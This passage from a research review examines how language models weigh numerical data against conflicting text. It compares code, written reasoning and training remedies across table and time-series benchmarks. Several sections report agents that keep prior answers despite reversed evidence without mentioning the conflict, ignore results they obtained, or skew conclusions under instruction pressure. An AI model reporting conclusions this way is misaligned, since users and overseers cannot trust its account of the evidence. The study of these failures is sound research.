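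The closest evidence comes from models that received the same series as both digits and a plot. In *CaTS-Bench* (2025), adding digits to a plot often lowered accuracy, including for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, though some newer models combined the two successfully. In an example from *TSRouter* (2026), a series begins with exponential growth, which models given only the digits mistook for a straight line, probably because the first increases were small. Qwen3-VL-32B and GLM-4.5V answered correctly from the plot alone but wrongly when they also received the digits. In that one question, the digits had too much influence rather than too little. But both inputs contained the same data, and neither was a verbal claim.

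Training may not teach a model with a time-series encoder how to handle a false claim about the series. ChatTS was trained on descriptions generated along with the series, so the two normally agree. A model trained only on such pairs gets no practice with text that contradicts the data. TimeSense adds a training objective that makes the model reconstruct the series. This encourages the model to retain the data but doesn't teach it how much weight to give the data when a sentence contradicts it.

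Qiu and colleagues' models would suit a conflict test, because they share a language model and training data but receive the series in different forms. For each version, researchers could make the nurse's note and the heart rates equally strong evidence, as described earlier, and then present them together. If the text version followed the note and the encoder version didn't, the form of the input would be affecting how much weight the model gives the numbers, not just how well it reads them. CADE's prompt states the series' statistics in digits, so researchers could also pair the first patient's vectors with the second patient's maximum of 90 and check whether the model still answered that the heart rate had passed 100. The two patients' vectors are identical, so a yes would mean the model had ignored the only figures that distinguish them.

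## Can reasoning, code or further training close the gap?

Reasoning, code and further training can greatly reduce calculation errors, but there is much less evidence that they correct underweighting. On questions about one company's records, code raised the score of GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, from 8 to 24 correct answers out of 27. But a computed result is still only one more piece of evidence in the context, and the model may ignore it or trust it too much. When researchers reversed the evidence in biological data, agents built on Claude models kept their original answers in 30% of runs.

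### One question, three remedies

Suppose a patient's table of vital signs lists heart rates of 101, 109 and 118 at 12:00, 13:00 and 14:00, and breathing rates of 18, 20 and 24 at the same times. The nurse's note describes the patient as stable. The ward calls a doctor once the heart rate is above 100 and the breathing rate is above 20. If a model is asked whether the patient needs a doctor and since when, the correct answer is yes, since 14:00. At 13:00 the breathing rate was exactly 20, so the rule didn't yet apply.

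With reasoning tokens, the model can write out both comparisons for each row and refer back to them. It can still miscopy a value or skip a row, especially in a long table. Wang and colleagues found that written reasoning increased models' attention to the table and that training on tables increased it further, but attention doesn't reliably show what affects the answer.

With code, the model writes a program, and a computer runs it on the table, here called "df":

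```
alarm = df[(df["heart rate"] > 100) & (df["breaths"] > 20)]
print(alarm["time"].iloc[0])
```

This prints 14:00 and would work equally well on a table with thousands of rows. But if the model writes ">= 20" instead of "> 20", the program prints 13:00 without warning.

Further training changes the model itself. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it tries many answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A model trained on tables might apply the ward's rule correctly without code, but fail on a kind of question it wasn't trained on.

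With any of these remedies, the model can end up with "14:00" and "the patient is stable" in the same context and still follow the note, answering that nobody needs to call a doctor.

### How much does code help?

*TableMaster* (Cao and Liu, 2025) compared written reasoning with code on WikiTableQuestions, using GPT-3.5 Turbo. Of the questions, 2,692 required a calculation and 1,652 didn't. With written reasoning, the model correctly answered 72.4% of the questions that didn't require a calculation, and its accuracy fell by 20.1% on those that did. When it reasoned in text before writing code, its accuracy fell by only 7.6%, to 59.1% on the calculation questions.

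If these declines are in percentage points, code was about 7 points ahead on calculation questions but about 6 behind on the others. Code without the written reasoning did worse on both kinds. Untidy tables also hurt code more. When Cao and Liu made the formats inconsistent and swapped rows with columns in about half the tables, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by 31.8% with code and 20.5% with written reasoning.

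The gains can be much larger with newer models and more data. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, on the records of a fictional company. One question asked what percentage of accounts in each size class had an urgent support ticket still open. Answering it required matching 250 accounts with 3,000 tickets. The table shows how many of 27 such questions each model answered correctly.

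| Model | Without code | With code | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 24 | +16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 8 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Each model had only one attempt per question, but for Astra and Sol the difference is far too large to be chance. It reflects reading as well as calculation, because without code the models had to read thousands of records in pieces, while a program could go through them all and return only the result. DeepSeek's score shows that a model also has to be good at writing the programs.

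For time series, how much code helps depends on the question. In *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026) gave gpt-oss-120b multiple-choice questions. It scored 65.3% when it read the digits, 70.4% when it could only examine them through code, and 78.0% when it had both. Guessing would score 40.1%. Part of code's advantage came from the model reaching its limit on reasoning tokens less often, in 4.2% of answers with code compared with 26.8% of answers from digits.

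Across the tests, code worked better than reading the digits for questions about whether a series kept the same statistical properties over time (46% against 28%), but worse for outliers (65% against 74%). Qwen3-Next-80B did worse with code alone than with digits alone, but it too did best with both.

Delgado, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *T-SMART*, isolated the effect of calculation more cleanly. They asked for numbers such as a mean or a standard deviation. Either Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite worked out the answer from the digits, or a program computed it using a fixed list of operations. The program's share of answers within 10% of the correct value was 29.5 percentage points higher.

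The program scored 36 points lower than the model on one quantity, the slope of a series, which 22 questions tested. An exact calculation doesn't help if it uses the wrong method or answers a different question. The whole system also scored only 33% on a group of questions that its operations mostly didn't cover.

### Programs that run and give the wrong answer

*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2026) reports that in four models, between 56% and 82% of failures with code were programs that ran and returned a wrong answer. Unlike crashes, these failures don't by themselves reveal that something is wrong. The tasks were algorithmic puzzles, but the same can happen with data.

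Rechtorík and colleagues describe an agent that had to say how the period of a square wave changed. It measured the period by looking for sign changes. When these stopped halfway through the series, the agent concluded that the wave had ended, but the pattern had changed instead. A language model that reviewed the agents' work found that about a quarter of the answers from code alone used a suitable general strategy but the wrong method within it. In nearly all of these, the agent also misinterpreted the result. The reviewer found almost no invented numbers, so the agents were mostly drawing wrong conclusions from real results.

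Even a correct program can return a misleading value. Gruenbaum and colleagues wrote eight further questions in which the obvious record was wrong or incomplete. For example, a customer's contract listed a service credit of 0%, but a salesperson had promised on a recorded call to add five percentage points for every month with an urgent support ticket, up to 15. The customer had opened urgent tickets in four months, so the right answer was the 15% maximum.

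The ability to run code didn't help the two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on these questions. The best agent got 18 of 24 attempts right. In the example, the spoken promise was better evidence than the figure in the contract, so training models to give figures more weight could make such errors more common.

### Training on numbers

Ordinary training scores digits the same way as words, without accounting for how far a wrong digit is from the correct one. Suppose the correct next digit is 8. One model gives 60% probability to 8 and 40% to 9, and another gives 60% to 8 and 40% to 1. The standard loss, the quantity that training minimizes, depends only on the probability of the correct token. It is −ln 0.6 = 0.51 for both models, although 9 is much closer to 8 than 1 is.

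Number Token Loss, which Chetverina describes as a complement to better tokenization, instead treats number tokens as quantities. A simple loss of this kind is the average distance from the correct digit:

loss = Σ (probability of each digit × its distance from the correct digit)

The first model's loss is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and the second's is 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, so training corrects the second more strongly. A weakness of this version is that, if each digit is a separate token, an error of one in the hundreds digit adds no more to the loss than an error of one in the units digit.

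Such a loss trains a model to write numbers more accurately, but doesn't directly train it to use the numbers it reads when making a judgement. If the correct answer is "call a doctor", there is no number token for the loss to act on.

Reinforcement learning on whole questions could have a broader effect because it can reward a final answer in any form. *TimeThink* (2026) compares a model trained this way on time-series questions with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that did not receive this training but could run code.

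| Questions | Trained model, no code | Untrained model with code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 72.8 | 83.7 |
| Combined, two sets | 73.1 and 73.4 | 66.8 and 68.7 |
| Outside the training distribution | 62.9 | 72.3 |
| Real-world data (SenTSR-Bench) | 35.5 | 25.8 |

The trained model scored about 10 points lower on artificial questions unlike those in its training. The model with code did better on these than on the combined questions, so they weren't simply harder. This suggests the gains from training carried over only partly. The trained model still did better on the real-world data, where simple calculations weren't enough. But it also received the series through an encoder, so training may not explain the whole difference.

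On tables, a specialist model can do better than code overall and still make elementary errors. *Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering* (2026) compares its own code-writing system with Table-R1, which answers directly from the table. On the WikiTableQuestions dataset, Table-R1 alone solved 768 questions, the code system alone solved 315, and both solved 2,783. On one question that only the code system solved, Table-R1 gave an average of 918.67 when the correct answer was 922. Some developers therefore train models to use tools. In *TimeART*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 100,000 worked examples of tool use with time series.

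### Training a model when to leave a forecast alone

Liu and colleagues come closest to training a model in how much weight to give a computed result. They asked models to revise a numerical forecast using text. Before this training, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 made the forecasts worse, raising the squared error from 0.729 to 0.878 times that of the naive forecast.

To create training examples, the researchers had a larger model propose five revisions of each forecast. They kept up to three that reduced the error. If none did, they added an example in which the model explains that the text doesn't justify a change and repeats the forecast. None of the five revisions helped in 29% of the test cases.

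Fine-tuning on these examples reduced Gemma's error to 0.650, well below that of the original forecast. The examples of leaving the forecast alone were important for avoiding large errors. Training only on cases where at least four of the five revisions had helped gave a 99th-percentile error of 3.70, worse than the original forecast's 2.62. Training on all the cases gave 1.74.

This is good evidence that training can improve how a model combines numbers and text. But these figures come from later data on the same 88 variables used in training, so they don't show whether the skill carries over to a patient's record or to unfamiliar series. The researchers set aside 11 other variables to test unfamiliar series.

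### When the data contradict what an agent already believes

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested whether agents change their conclusions when the data change. The agents wrote code to analyse data files and answer 18 biology questions, such as which type of cell uses a particular gene most. Claude agents answered 95% correctly with the data. Without it, they still answered 83% correctly, because they already knew the biology or could rule out the other options.

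The researchers then edited the files so that the data supported a different answer, and checked each edit with a statistic they had chosen in advance. The Claude agents followed the reversed evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the reversed evidence in 59% of runs and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 72%, so the more capable model wasn't more responsive.

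Inability to analyse the data can't explain most of this. On the ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes, which left the evidence intact but made prior knowledge much less useful. The share of runs that followed the reversed data then rose from 58% to 93%. Agents that kept the old answer also seem to have noticed a problem, since they reported that the data fully supported it in only 13% of runs. Zhang and Li call this "noticing without acting", and it looks very much like underweighting.

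Some of that resistance may be reasonable, since a biologist might also distrust a file that contradicts a well-established fact. But most of the agents that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict, and the agents followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary only slightly more often (67%). The competing belief came mainly from training, not from a sentence in the context, so the experiment doesn't show how the same agents would treat the nurse's note.

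Agents also often fail to use results they have gathered. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 25,000 runs on scientific tasks. In 68% of the records analysed, an agent obtained a result and then did not use it. Only 26% included an agent revising a belief after seeing evidence against it.

These figures probably overstate the harm. Unused results were most common in routine tasks (82%), which agents generally completed more reliably, and least common in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%). Some of the unused results may not have mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models tested, also labelled the steps, so it was partly judging its own work. None of the three is still among the strongest models.

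### When the instructions favour a conclusion

*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) tested a verbal influence more directly by giving a model fixed summaries of statistical results and varying only the instructions. When the results showed a genuine effect, the model reached no wrong conclusions in 30 attempts with a neutral request. When asked to be "as brutally critical as possible", it wrongly dismissed the effect as untrustworthy in 29 of 30 attempts. That request also told the model to look only for weaknesses, so some of these reports may reflect obedience more than a mistaken belief.

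The influence of the instruction's wording depended heavily on the statistics, and it didn't always push the conclusion in the requested direction. When a study was too small to settle the question, asking the model to find positive signals led to a wrong conclusion in all 30 attempts, but mostly because the model declared too confidently that there was no effect. When the statistics showed another explanation for the apparent effect, none of the four instructions changed the conclusion in 120 attempts.

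An agent could also record how far each result changes its belief. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), agents assign a probability to every hypothesis and update it as results arrive. One hypothesis fell from 0.50 to 0.14. By Bayes' rule, the agent had treated the evidence as about six times as likely if the hypothesis was false than if it was true, and a reader can check whether that ratio was reasonable. But the protocol doesn't guarantee that an agent will use its results. In one run, a model proposed three hypotheses, ran calculations, and abandoned all three without attaching any results to them.
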